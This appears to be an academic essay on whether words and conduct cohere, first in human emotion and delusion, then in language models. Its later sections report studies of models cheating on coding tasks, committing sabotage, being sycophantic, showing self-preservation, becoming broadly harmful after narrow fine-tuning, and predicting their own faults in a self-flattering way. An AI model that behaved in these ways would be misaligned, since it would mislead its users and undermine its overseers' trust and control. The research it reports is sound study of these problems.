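The two kinds of correlation can even have opposite signs. Suppose three passengers rate their fear from 0 to 10 at three moments, and an observer scores how hard they grip the armrest:

| | Boarding (fear, grip) | Take-off (fear, grip) | Cruising (fear, grip) | Average (fear, grip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 6, 1 | 8, 3 | 7, 2 | 7, 2 |
| Greg | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
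| Hana | 1, 6 | 3, 8 | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |

Each passenger grips harder when more afraid, so the correlation within each person is 1. Across their averages it is −1, because the most frightened passenger grips least. Perhaps Farah has weak hands, or gives high ratings to feelings Hana would call mild. Conversely, nervous flyers might have faster pulses on average than calm ones, even though no one's pulse rises and falls with their fear during the flight.

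A correlation across people helps an investigator predict, from questionnaires alone, which passengers will grip hardest. But to find out whether Farah's grip will loosen as her fear subsides, the investigator has to observe Farah more than once.

Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005), in *The tie that binds*, studied correlations within people. They showed 59 participants a film with amusing and sad parts. The participants turned a dial to show from second to second how amused they felt and, on another viewing, how sad. Trained coders rated the participants' facial expressions in a similar way, and sensors recorded heart activity, sweating and movement. People who watched without a dial reacted much the same, so the dial doesn't seem to have disturbed the emotions.

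People's feelings and facial expressions correlated closely, at a little over 0.7 on average for both amusement and sadness. Bodily responses correlated only modestly with feelings and expressions. Amusement went with a more active heart and more sweating, while sadness, if anything, went with less sweating. The more amused people were, the more closely their facial expressions and bodily responses correlated, but this did not hold for sadness.

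*Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024), a later review, found weaker links overall. Correlations between feeling and behaviour averaged 0.49 in five American studies, and correlations between feeling and physiology averaged 0.28 in seven. Individual correlations between feeling and behaviour ranged from −0.74 to 0.92. A few people's faces apparently moved in the opposite direction to their feelings, so even a high average would not show that Anna's face is a good guide to what she feels.

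These averages may be too high. Blood pressure reacts more slowly than a smile, so researchers compare the two records at various delays and often keep the largest correlation. Delays of up to ten seconds in either direction, in one-second steps, give 21 correlations, and the largest will usually be above zero even for unrelated records. The review also ignored minus signs when it averaged the results. A Japanese study reported its results both with and without the signs, and the two versions looked quite different.

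Another complication is that a sad scene could lower a viewer's mood and turn down the corners of her mouth at the same moment, even if neither affected the other. One check is to compare her feelings with a different viewer's face. If that face matches her feelings almost as well as her own face does, the film accounts for most of the match. In two studies that included supposedly neutral films, feelings and responses mostly went together about as closely as they did during emotional films. Coherence might therefore not be special to emotion, although some viewers seem to have disliked the neutral films.

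The link between feeling and expression also appears outside the laboratory. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, the intensity of players' feelings correlated with the intensity of their expressions at 0.58 after points they won and 0.64 after points they lost.

How closely a feeling matches a bodily response also depends on which aspect of the feeling people report. In a 2020 study of 44 Austrian students, which Mauss and colleagues include in their review, sweating correlated at 0.22 with ratings of how pleasant a film felt and at 0.57 with ratings of how arousing it felt, so asking only about pleasantness would have understated the connection. Activity in the muscle that produces a frown correlated more strongly with pleasantness (0.39) than with arousal (0.20).

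*Intraindividual Variability Matters* (Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide variation within people. In the main sample, 483 people rated how arousing they found a set of pictures. When the researchers ordered each person's responses by felt arousal and then averaged them across people, similar levels of arousal went with similar amounts of sweating. When they instead compared the responses within each person before averaging, the results better fitted the view that equally arousing experiences can produce quite different bodily responses. This second pattern was also more typical of individuals. Some of the variation is probably noise, which averaging removes along with real differences. But the close match between felt arousal and sweating seems to describe the average across viewers and few of the individual viewers.

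As with attitudes, correlations cannot settle whether the responses that make up an emotion have a common cause. James Coan illustrates the alternatives with a charging bear. On one view, the bear activates a fear mechanism, which makes the person run, speeds up her heart and frightens her. On the other, the situation requires running and a faster heart, and "fear" names the combination. A bear in a zoo requires neither, so someone might feel nervous without her pulse rising.

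Experiments that interfere with one response are more informative. In two studies, when people tried to hide their emotions, their feelings were less closely linked to their facial expressions, as expected, but also to their bodily responses. This suggests that the tracks are not independent, unless the effort of keeping a straight face directly affects the heart.

### Losing a track

Brain injury and mental illness can remove a response. People with the *Capgras delusion*, who take someone close to them for an impostor, can see that the "impostor" looks just like the real person. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that these patients recognise the face but lack the emotional response that normally comes with it. In 1997 they and their colleagues tested five people with the delusion. Other people, including psychiatric patients without the delusion, sweat a little more when they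 see familiar faces than when they see strangers', but these five did not.

*Prosopagnosia* is an inability to recognise people by their faces. In 1984 Russell Bauer showed a man with this condition photographs of people he knew and read out five names for each. The man did no better than guessing when he tried to pick the right name. But his skin conductance rose most at the right name about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Only some people with prosopagnosia respond like this.

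Capgras patients may have lost less than it seems. William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran described a man who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but not when he spoke to them on the telephone. He had apparently kept his feelings for them, but seeing them no longer triggered those feelings. He had lost the track from his parents' faces to warmth but kept the one from their voices. Skin conductance tests also measure sweating, which is only a sign of arousal, so they cannot show whether a patient lacks love or just alertness.

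Damage to the *ventromedial* part of the frontal lobes, low down and near the middle, can separate what people say from what they do. The best-known case is EVR, a man who lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice after surgery for a brain tumour. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict the consequences of each and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. Yet after listing sensible options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

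Damasio's explanation is that such patients lack the bodily feelings that normally steer people away from bad choices. In a gambling task by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, players choose cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the end. Three of six patients with this damage could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. However, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2005 that patients did as well as healthy people if the bad decks did not begin with a run of wins. Perhaps they have difficulty giving up a preference once they have formed it. On either explanation, anyone who predicted these three players' next card from what they said about the decks would have been wrong.

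### What a double dissociation shows

Bauer's patient alone does not show that identifying a face and responding to it bodily depend on different processes. Perhaps both use one store of memories, and identifying a face requires more of it. Suppose someone needs 70 per cent of the store intact to identify a face but only 30 per cent to respond to it. An injury that left 50 per cent would then abolish identification and spare the response. But no injury to that store could abolish the response and spare identification, as happens in Capgras patients.

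Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*: one patient loses A and keeps B, while another loses B and keeps A. It is Sternberg's test for separate modules, with injuries in place of experimental treatments. In 1995 Daniel Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio found the same pattern when they compared people who had prosopagnosia with people who had ventromedial damage. Those with ventromedial damage could identify familiar faces but did not sweat more when they saw them. But they did not think their relatives were impostors, so the missing response alone cannot cause the Capgras delusion. Many researchers therefore think that people with the delusion also have a second problem, which stops them from rejecting an implausible idea.

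One objection to inferring separate components from a double dissociation is that chance can produce the pattern. Suppose 200 people with no impairment take two tests, and each test wrongly fails one person in ten. About 18 people will fail only the first test and about 18 only the second. A researcher who published one case of each kind would appear to have found a double dissociation. Retesting the same people would expose the mistake, unless the same errors recurred.

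David Plaut raised a deeper objection in 1995, using a simulated neural network that linked written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired abstract words, while severe damage to another mostly impaired concrete ones, yet both sets helped to process all the words. So two injuries can have opposite effects on two abilities even if neither ability has a component of its own. An injured brain may also reorganise itself, and then a patient's performance does not show what a healthy brain would do without the damaged part.

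Plaut's objection matters less for whether tracks are separable in cause, because the network's two abilities were largely separable in that sense, even though the network had no separate parts for separate kinds of word. Separability in cause leaves open whether the tracks are separable in identity, as it did with Anna's dread and her crossing. A philosopher who thinks that recognising one's wife is a single disposition can say that injury has left each patient with part of it.

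### Whether a person with a delusion believes it

If a man with the Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced his wife, we might expect him to call the police, worry about where she is and fear the stranger in his house. Some patients do act, and a few have attacked the supposed impostor. Others live amicably with the supposed impostor and never look for the missing wife. In 1979 Michael Alexander, Donald Stuss and Frank Benson described a man who said that he had two almost identical families. When an interviewer asked what he would think if someone else told him this story, he said he would find it extremely hard to believe.

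Gregory Currie has suggested that people with delusions may be imagining something and mistaking it for a belief. In 2005 Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie argued that delusions are beliefs, using Schwitzgebel's account, on which a believer need not have every disposition in the stereotype for that belief. They said that the absence of the expected actions and feelings need not count against a belief if the person's unusual condition explains it. For instance, a patient who says an impostor has replaced a relative may be too apathetic to search for the relative, or may have learned that talking about impostors keeps him in hospital.

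Maura Tumulty replied in 2011 that the dispositional account does not support this conclusion. If a believer can lack many of the usual dispositions, we need some way to distinguish a believer with an excuse from someone who does not believe. Tumulty thinks this has to come from our ordinary norms about how a believer should think, feel and act. She argues that, by those norms, people with delusions do not count as believing them. If we relaxed the norms enough to excuse these patients, saying that they believed anything would no longer mean much.

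Tumulty is right that an explanation is not always an excuse. Illness may explain why a patient does not act as a believer would, but it might do so by explaining why he does not fully believe. For example, the missing response to his wife's face helps explain why he thinks she is someone else, but not why he isn't worried about his real wife. The missing response and the missing worry belong to different affective tracks, since seeing her face should trigger one and thinking she is missing should trigger the other. If he can still feel warmly towards his wife when he hears her on the telephone, he can presumably worry about her too.

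But Tumulty's conclusion seems too general, because patients differ. Someone who barricades his bedroom door against the impostor matches most of the stereotype. The man with two families matches much less of it, and Schwitzgebel, who has written about delusions, would call many such patients in-between cases. An investigator could test whether a patient's inaction is excused by looking at how he responds to other losses. His failure to search for his wife shows little about what he believes if he would not search for a missing wallet or dog either, but it shows a good deal more if he searches the whole house for the wallet.

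## Whether language models do what they say they value

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can start each conversation with no record of the last. Researchers can therefore question a model thousands of times, and test its conduct just as often, whereas a patient whose therapist keeps asking how frightened he is will start repeating himself. To find out what a model values, researchers give it a questionnaire written for people, ask which of two outcomes it prefers, or record what it does when given a task, such as advising a user or carrying out a job it has picked. The first two methods record only what the model says.

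Most of a model's acts are also words, so its verbal track is harder to separate from its other tracks than Anna's is. But people may act on a model's advice in a way that they don't act on its answers to a questionnaire.

### Broad traits and narrow tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and on self-regulation. In tasks adapted from psychology, the models then decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game, paired names typical of different social groups with good or bad words, rated their confidence in factual answers, and answered moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed. Agreeable people tend to give way to others, so a model that calls itself agreeable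 should change more of its answers to suit the user.

Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Qwen3-235B had 82 per cent of its links in the human direction.

The two measures were badly matched, since agreeableness covers far more than moral dilemmas. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a particular behaviour. There was also little variation to explain, because each model's 27 runs differed only in the general instructions, the amount of randomness in the output and chance. The study therefore tested whether GPT-4o gave way more often under settings where it rated itself more agreeable. If Anna filled in 27 questionnaires in one afternoon, the small differences between them would hardly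 predict how she walked home, even if every one described her well.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, repeated the comparison with better-matched questions. They asked 11 models about the specific behaviour they were going to test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, stated intentions and attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across the card game, the confidence task and the dilemmas, which is within the usual range for people. The best Big Five trait for each task correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07.

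Individual models varied widely around the average, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the test of social bias, the correlation was −0.59, so models that said more firmly that they would avoid bias tended to make more stereotyped pairings.

When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between what models said and what they did held for honesty and social bias but disappeared for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Within one conversation, a model bases each answer partly on its earlier ones, so stating an intention can itself cause the behaviour. Sycophancy therefore resembles a network, in which one response causes another, while the responses that show social bias probably have a common cause in the model's training. A company that questions a model before releasing it can rely only on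 links that hold across separate conversations, because its customers will start new conversations.

### Values in general and advice in particular

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 47 people, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, benevolence and power. Both groups first completed a questionnaire that describes various people and asks how similar the respondent is to each. They then responded to dilemmas taken from Reddit by choosing among four courses of action, each expressing a different value. The importance models gave the ten values in the questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.32 with how often they chose the corresponding actions, compared with 0.41 for people.

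These correlations do not show that models are less consistent than people. Each is based on ten values, and with ten independent points a correlation of 0.32 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.39 to 0.79. Averaging over ten models hardly narrows the interval, because the models gave such similar answers.

The models' choices in the dilemmas correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, and their average choices correlated with the people's average at 0.99. This suggests that some of the actions were better advice than others. Two language models had written the options. If the option for "power" was usually to bully a colleague, even someone who cared a good deal about power would avoid it. In Campbell's terms, choosing that option is a harder act than ticking a box about wanting to be in charge.

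Unreliability seems to explain less of the gap. Rewording the instructions changed the models' questionnaire scores by about 9 per cent and their choices by 2.5 per cent, which is too little to produce a gap this large. The people were less consistent, giving the same answer to only 69 per cent of the dilemmas they saw twice. The models understood the values. When Huang and colleagues told four of them to pick the action that expressed a given value, they were right 89 per cent of the time.

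Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, matched the topics more closely by asking about values and actions in the same situation. Four models read a user's dilemma and marked each of Schwartz's values as one to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally in advising that user. In separate runs they wrote the advice, either immediately or after reasoning through four steps. Another model then judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. The table gives the agreement between the stated and expressed values on 500 dilemmas, using a score that gives equal weight to the three labels and would be 1 if they always matched:

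| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning widened the gap in three models and narrowed it slightly in Gemini-3-Flash. In GPT-4o, part of the loss came between the reasoning and the advice, since achievement, power or stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply.

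Expressing values in advice was still harder than stating them. A model can mark eight values as worth encouraging, but two paragraphs of useful advice have room for only a few of them, and Rakshit and colleagues counted any value that the advice left out as neutral. The judging model also made mistakes. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.62 on a scale that corrects for chance, while two humans agreed with each other at 0.75 or more. These faults lower all the scores in the table, so they explain why agreement is low better than they explain why it usually fell after reasoning. By another of the paper's measures, the gap between stated and expressed values is modest. GPT-4o's stated and expressed labels differed by about a third of a step per value, where one step is the distance from "neutral" to "encourage".

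### Naming the reason for a choice

A model might fail to act on its general values but still correctly identify why it made a particular choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this in four families of models, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how readily patients keep taking it). For each choice, the models also named the attribute that mattered most.

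To infer what really drove the choices, they fitted an equation to thousands of earlier ones:

> ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *d*ᵢ is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute *i*, *β*ᵢ is the weight the model gives that attribute, and *β*₀ allows for a bias towards whichever option is labelled A. Suppose a model has no such bias and its weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for adherence. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and two levels better on adherence, but one level worse on safety. Efficacy contributes 1.0, adherence 0.8 and safety −0.9, for a total of 0.9, so the model chooses A with probability 0.71. Efficacy counts as the driver because it contributes most.

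The equation predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, so the models were following fairly stable priorities. The attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice 61.0 per cent of the time. The model made the choice and named the attribute in the same reply, about the same decision, so differences in topic or difficulty cannot explain the mismatches.

However, the inferred driver is only an estimate. In the example, a model that named adherence would count as wrong even though adherence mattered almost as much as efficacy. The figure could also hardly exceed 80 per cent, because when the equation predicts the wrong option, the inferred driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected. But some answers were easy. If all levels are equally common, then in about a quarter of the problems each option beats the other on exactly one attribute, and a model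 could name the right attribute without any insight into its own priorities.

Extended reasoning raised the agreement for three of the four model families in all three kinds of choice. When GPT-5-mini chose software, for example, agreement rose from 62 to 77 per cent. Rakshit and colleagues found a fall instead, but their models had to apply several values throughout a piece of advice, while these had to pick out one consideration from four.

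Freedman and Toni draw on Schwitzgebel's superficialism and conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", which are local priorities that guide their choices but which they can only partly put into words. This seems fair, as long as "belief" isn't taken to imply the feelings in Schwitzgebel's stereotype, which the experiment did not test.

### Preferences, prices and effort

Whether a model's words match its choices also matters to people who think it might have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for it. If it does, satisfying its preferences would probably be good for it, and someone who wanted to treat it well would need to know what those preferences were. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) argue in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* that if verbal and behavioural tests of preference agree under many conditions, both probably measure the same thing.

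They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of letters, which it could read and answer. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive chores and harsh criticism. When all the rooms were free to enter, Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters in the room on its favourite topics and about 2 in each of the others. Sonnet 4 read 9.8 in that room and at most 3.1 in any other. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 read only 26 per cent of its letters there, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance.

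Tagliabue and Dung then made the favourite room cost 20 coins and the critical one 2. Opus 4 still read more favourite letters than critical ones (6.0 to 4.0), while Sonnet 4 read almost as many critical letters as favourite ones. In another condition, the models earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the critical one. Opus 4 still slightly favoured its preferred topics, but Sonnet 4 read 4.6 critical letters to 2.5 favourite ones, and Sonnet 3.7 read 5.8 to 2.3.

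A model that follows the coins may still have been honest about its interests, just as people leave a novel they are enjoying to go to work. But nobody had told the models what the coins were for, so Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 may have collected them because they had learned in training to raise a number. The topics matched well, but reliability was weak because there were only ten sessions per condition, Sonnet 4 often got stuck in loops, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as though it had run out of coins when it had plenty.

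Tagliabue and Dung also gave four models a questionnaire on autonomy, purpose in life and other aspects of well-being. The scores generally shifted under changes that should not have mattered, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word. Most of the other models they tried often refused to answer such questions. As they point out, if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are no evidence that it has none, and the same would apply to a model trained to say that it was suffering. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether their tests measure welfare. Opus 4's choices are fairly good evidence that it has preferences in the sense of stable tendencies to choose, but they don't show whether satisfying those preferences does it any good.

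A later study, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), covers more models, twenty from ten providers. Each model had to perform the tasks it chose. The models had similar preferences, and they chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

A preference may also affect how hard someone works. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked for such effects in five leading models, which they do not name. They measured each model's preferences among possible recipients of donations, once through pairwise choices and once through a direct ranking. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92, so the preferences were reliable. They then tested conduct in separate conversations:

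- The models' advice on where a user should donate correlated with their preferences at between 0.94 and 0.98.
- They refused to give such advice more often when it concerned recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.
- When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they liked, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relation.
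- On longer tasks that required several steps and the use of tools, preferences had no detectable effect.

The preferences predicted behaviour better when the behaviour was closer to the original question. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are almost the same question, so a correlation of 0.98 between the answers shows little beyond the model's consistency.

The last two results might mean only that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, addressed this by using tasks on which models produced better or worse work when explicitly urged to. As a reward for good work, they then promised outcomes that the models had ranked high or low in forced choices. No model did better work on any task for a highly preferred outcome than for a dispreferred one or for no reward. We would hesitate to say that a person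 wanted something if she always picked it from a list but never made any effort to get it. These models seem to have the part of wanting that shows in choices but not the part that shows in effort.

Forced choices can also make a model appear to have a preference, because it must name one of two outcomes even if it is indifferent between them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models and found that answers to binary questions mix real preferences with artefacts of the question. A gap between stated and revealed preferences may therefore come partly from the way researchers ask. Planning can also create a gap, since a player may act against a preference now to gain more later. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing stated preferences only with choices in the last round of each game, when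 there is nothing left to plan for. Mismatches remained, and the most consistent one concerned how much money the model itself received.

### Whether a self-description is about the model that gives it

Even when a model's words do predict its conduct, they may not show that it knows anything about itself. Suppose it says that it would give in to a user about philosophy more readily than about arithmetic, and it does. Nearly every model may behave like that, in which case a well-informed stranger could have said the same. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with nine sets of evaluations, covering sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks, among other things. Their models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way in various situations, and they correlated the predictions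 with what it did:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after reading the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after reading the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after reading the questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

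Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI in general, and worse than observing other models. Presenting the situation as a conflict between the model's own stated values gave a correlation of only 0.09. Newer and larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

This experiment meets the earlier objections better than most. When a model has read the exact questions before predicting its behaviour, a mismatch in topic cannot explain the gap between prediction and behaviour, at least where the test was a single exchange. Blandfort and Pawar also estimated the highest correlation that noise in the behaviour would allow. Predictions made after reading the questions typically reached about 27 per cent of that maximum.

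Given the record of a model's past behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's future behaviour with a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for models given their own records. This suggests that the difficulty of estimating a rate, even for someone who knows the facts, does not fully explain the low correlations. The models' predictions were also biased in their own favour. Where a high rate would be harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure on any subject.

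Predicting one's own faults may be a special case, because training gives models an incentive to deny them. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, studied working habits that are mostly neither good nor bad, such as whether a model asks the user questions before answering. They observed 18 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 86 everyday tasks and classified their behaviour on 23 habits. They then asked 14 of the models to choose the description that best fitted their usual behaviour. The models chose the behaviour they had shown most often for 50.9 per cent of the habits, compared with 33.3 per cent for random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest, at 69.6 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 34.8 per cent.

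The questions used the same categories as the observations, and the models' habits were stable enough that Song and colleagues could take a profile built from half of the tasks and pick out the same model's profile on the other half about 90 per cent of the time. So the models had definite habits to report, and they often reported them incorrectly. Even their correct answers may not reflect self-knowledge, because Song and colleagues did not check whether the models would have described an average AI agent in the same words.

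### A general factor in how models behave

Despite these gaps, Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a great deal of order in how models behave. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios designed to test 37 behaviours, including honesty, protecting privacy and accepting correction. In one scenario, a user claims business experience to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism of his plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 to 5, and on a sample of 50 scenarios its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters.

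Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation across the 37 behaviours, and the next for only 7.8 per cent. Models that did well on one behaviour generally did well on the others. Petrova and Burden compare this to the general factor in human intelligence, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

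The exception was self-preservation, with a weight of −0.113. This is so close to zero that, with only 24 models, it is safer to say that a model's general score doesn't predict its self-preservation. Petrova and Burden instead conclude that generally well-behaved models are less self-preserving. But 5 was the best score on their scale, so if they scored self-preservation like everything else, a negative weight means that the well-behaved models did slightly worse on it.

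The general score also correlated at 0.72 with capability in the 19 models that had a capability measure, so the two share about 52 per cent of their variance. Part of what looks like good character may therefore be skill at working out what a complicated situation requires. There were also fewer models than behaviours, so the pattern may change with more models.

These findings are consistent with the gaps between what models say and what they do, because Petrova and Burden measured only what models do. For example, three models might score 5, 4 and 3 on tests of honesty and the same on tests of privacy, so that the two behaviours correlate perfectly. If all three say that honesty is extremely important to them, their answers don't distinguish the model that scored 5 from the one that scored 3. A strong general factor across models is therefore compatible with any relation between what one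 model says and what it does.

Each model could also be quite inconsistent despite the pattern across models, just as a link between fear and grip strength across flyers need not hold within any one flyer. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the pattern may have arisen because developers who train a model against one fault tend to train it against others.

The working habits that Song and colleagues studied are much less closely related. Knowing how a model behaved on one of the 23 habits during a task reduced the uncertainty about another by only 3.4 per cent on average. The two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues compared labels from individual tasks, while Petrova and Burden compared each model's average scores, in which chance variation between scenarios partly cancels out. The studies also covered different kinds of behaviour. Developers broadly agree that a model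 should be honest and protect privacy, so they encourage both, but they don't agree on whether it should ask questions before it answers.

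## Whether changing one track of a language model changes the others

The models that Petrova and Burden tested may behave uniformly well or badly only because developers tend to train for honesty and privacy together. If so, training a model in honesty alone might not change how it handles privacy. Correlations between models can't settle this. To test whether the tracks are separable in cause, someone has to train only one behaviour and see whether the other changes too.

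Language models suit this test better than people do. A therapist who breaks Anna's habit of crossing the road can't know how Anna would have felt by then without treatment, but a researcher can copy a model, change only the copy and compare the two. Researchers can change a model's behavior in three main ways. A *prompt* gives the model instructions for one conversation and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples, which makes a lasting change to the numbers that determine its output. *Steering* adds a pattern to the model's internal activity while it produces text.

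Even when a change to one track spreads to another, the reason may be unclear. If training a model to write bad code also changes its opinions, the change in how it codes might have affected its opinions, or the training might have changed something that produces both.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means behaving contrary to what the developers intended. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on incorrect trivia and on bad advice about various subjects.

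Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned six copies of the model Qwen 2.5 32B. One copy learned from insecure code, and the others from bad advice about money, medicine, extreme sports, law or security. Each copy then answered 350 questions ten times each, on topics such as stereotypes and dangerous activities, and another model rated the answers for harm. Depending on the copy, between 65 and 97 per cent of the questions received at least one harmful answer. The change was less complete than these figures suggest, because a model that gave a harmful answer one time in five would still give at least one in ten tries 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89).

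Misconduct can also spread without deliberately bad examples. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found that models which learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks also committed sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard safety training then made such a model behave well in ordinary chat but not when it carried out tasks on its own.

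Training a language model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 good replies to harmful requests. Another model had written these replies by following one of four "constitutions", based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics or subordination to humans. For some copies, the harmful requests were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. These copies also became safer on kinds of request excluded from their training, such as requests for misinformation. Even the copy that improved least gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

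Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the copies whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. After consequentialist training, the copies' answers became more utilitarian and less duty-based, and after Kantian training they shifted the other way. A learned habit of refusing anything suspicious could have produced the same improvement, but it can't explain these opposite shifts. Training the models to answer harmful requests in a certain way had changed the ethical views they stated, although some of the change may have come from vocabulary, since a consequentialist refusal will tend to mention consequences.

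How far the training's effects spread also depended on its content. The copy with the virtue-ethics constitution was safest after training on a broad mix of harmful requests, while the copy with the consequentialist constitution was safest after training only on harassment requests.

### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe their learned behaviour without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained a model on examples of choices to prefer gambles to safe rewards. It described its attitude to risk correctly every time they asked. A model trained to write insecure code described its code correctly in 82 to 85 per cent of its answers, depending on how much of the model the training could alter.

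Bozoukov and colleagues then fitted a single steering pattern to examples of each behaviour. Adding the pattern to a model produced correct self-descriptions about as often as fine-tuning did, which suggests that one small change causes both the behaviour and the description. The patterns for risk and for code were almost unrelated, and when the researchers swapped them, only 10 to 22 per cent of the descriptions were correct. The results therefore don't suggest a general capacity for self-knowledge.

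The match between a model's choices and its description of itself may not involve self-knowledge. If a change makes a model favour anything risky, the model will pick the riskier gamble and will also pick the word "risk" when asked what it prefers. The results of *Looking Inward* (2024) are harder to explain this way. Researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the models did so better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed the models' behaviour, the models adjusted their predictions. But Blandfort and Pawar tested models without this training, and those models predicted their own behaviour poorly.

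### When words and conduct separate

Weckauff and colleagues also gave their six models descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system, and asked which they more closely resembled:

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the badly behaved system |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical and sports advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
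| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

All six models behaved badly. Three described their behavior as bad, while the other three always identified with the good system, though on a separate scale they rated themselves somewhat worse than the original model rated itself. Weckauff and colleagues found a similar but less sharp division when they repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B. They don't know why training on bad medical advice affects models differently from training on bad legal advice.

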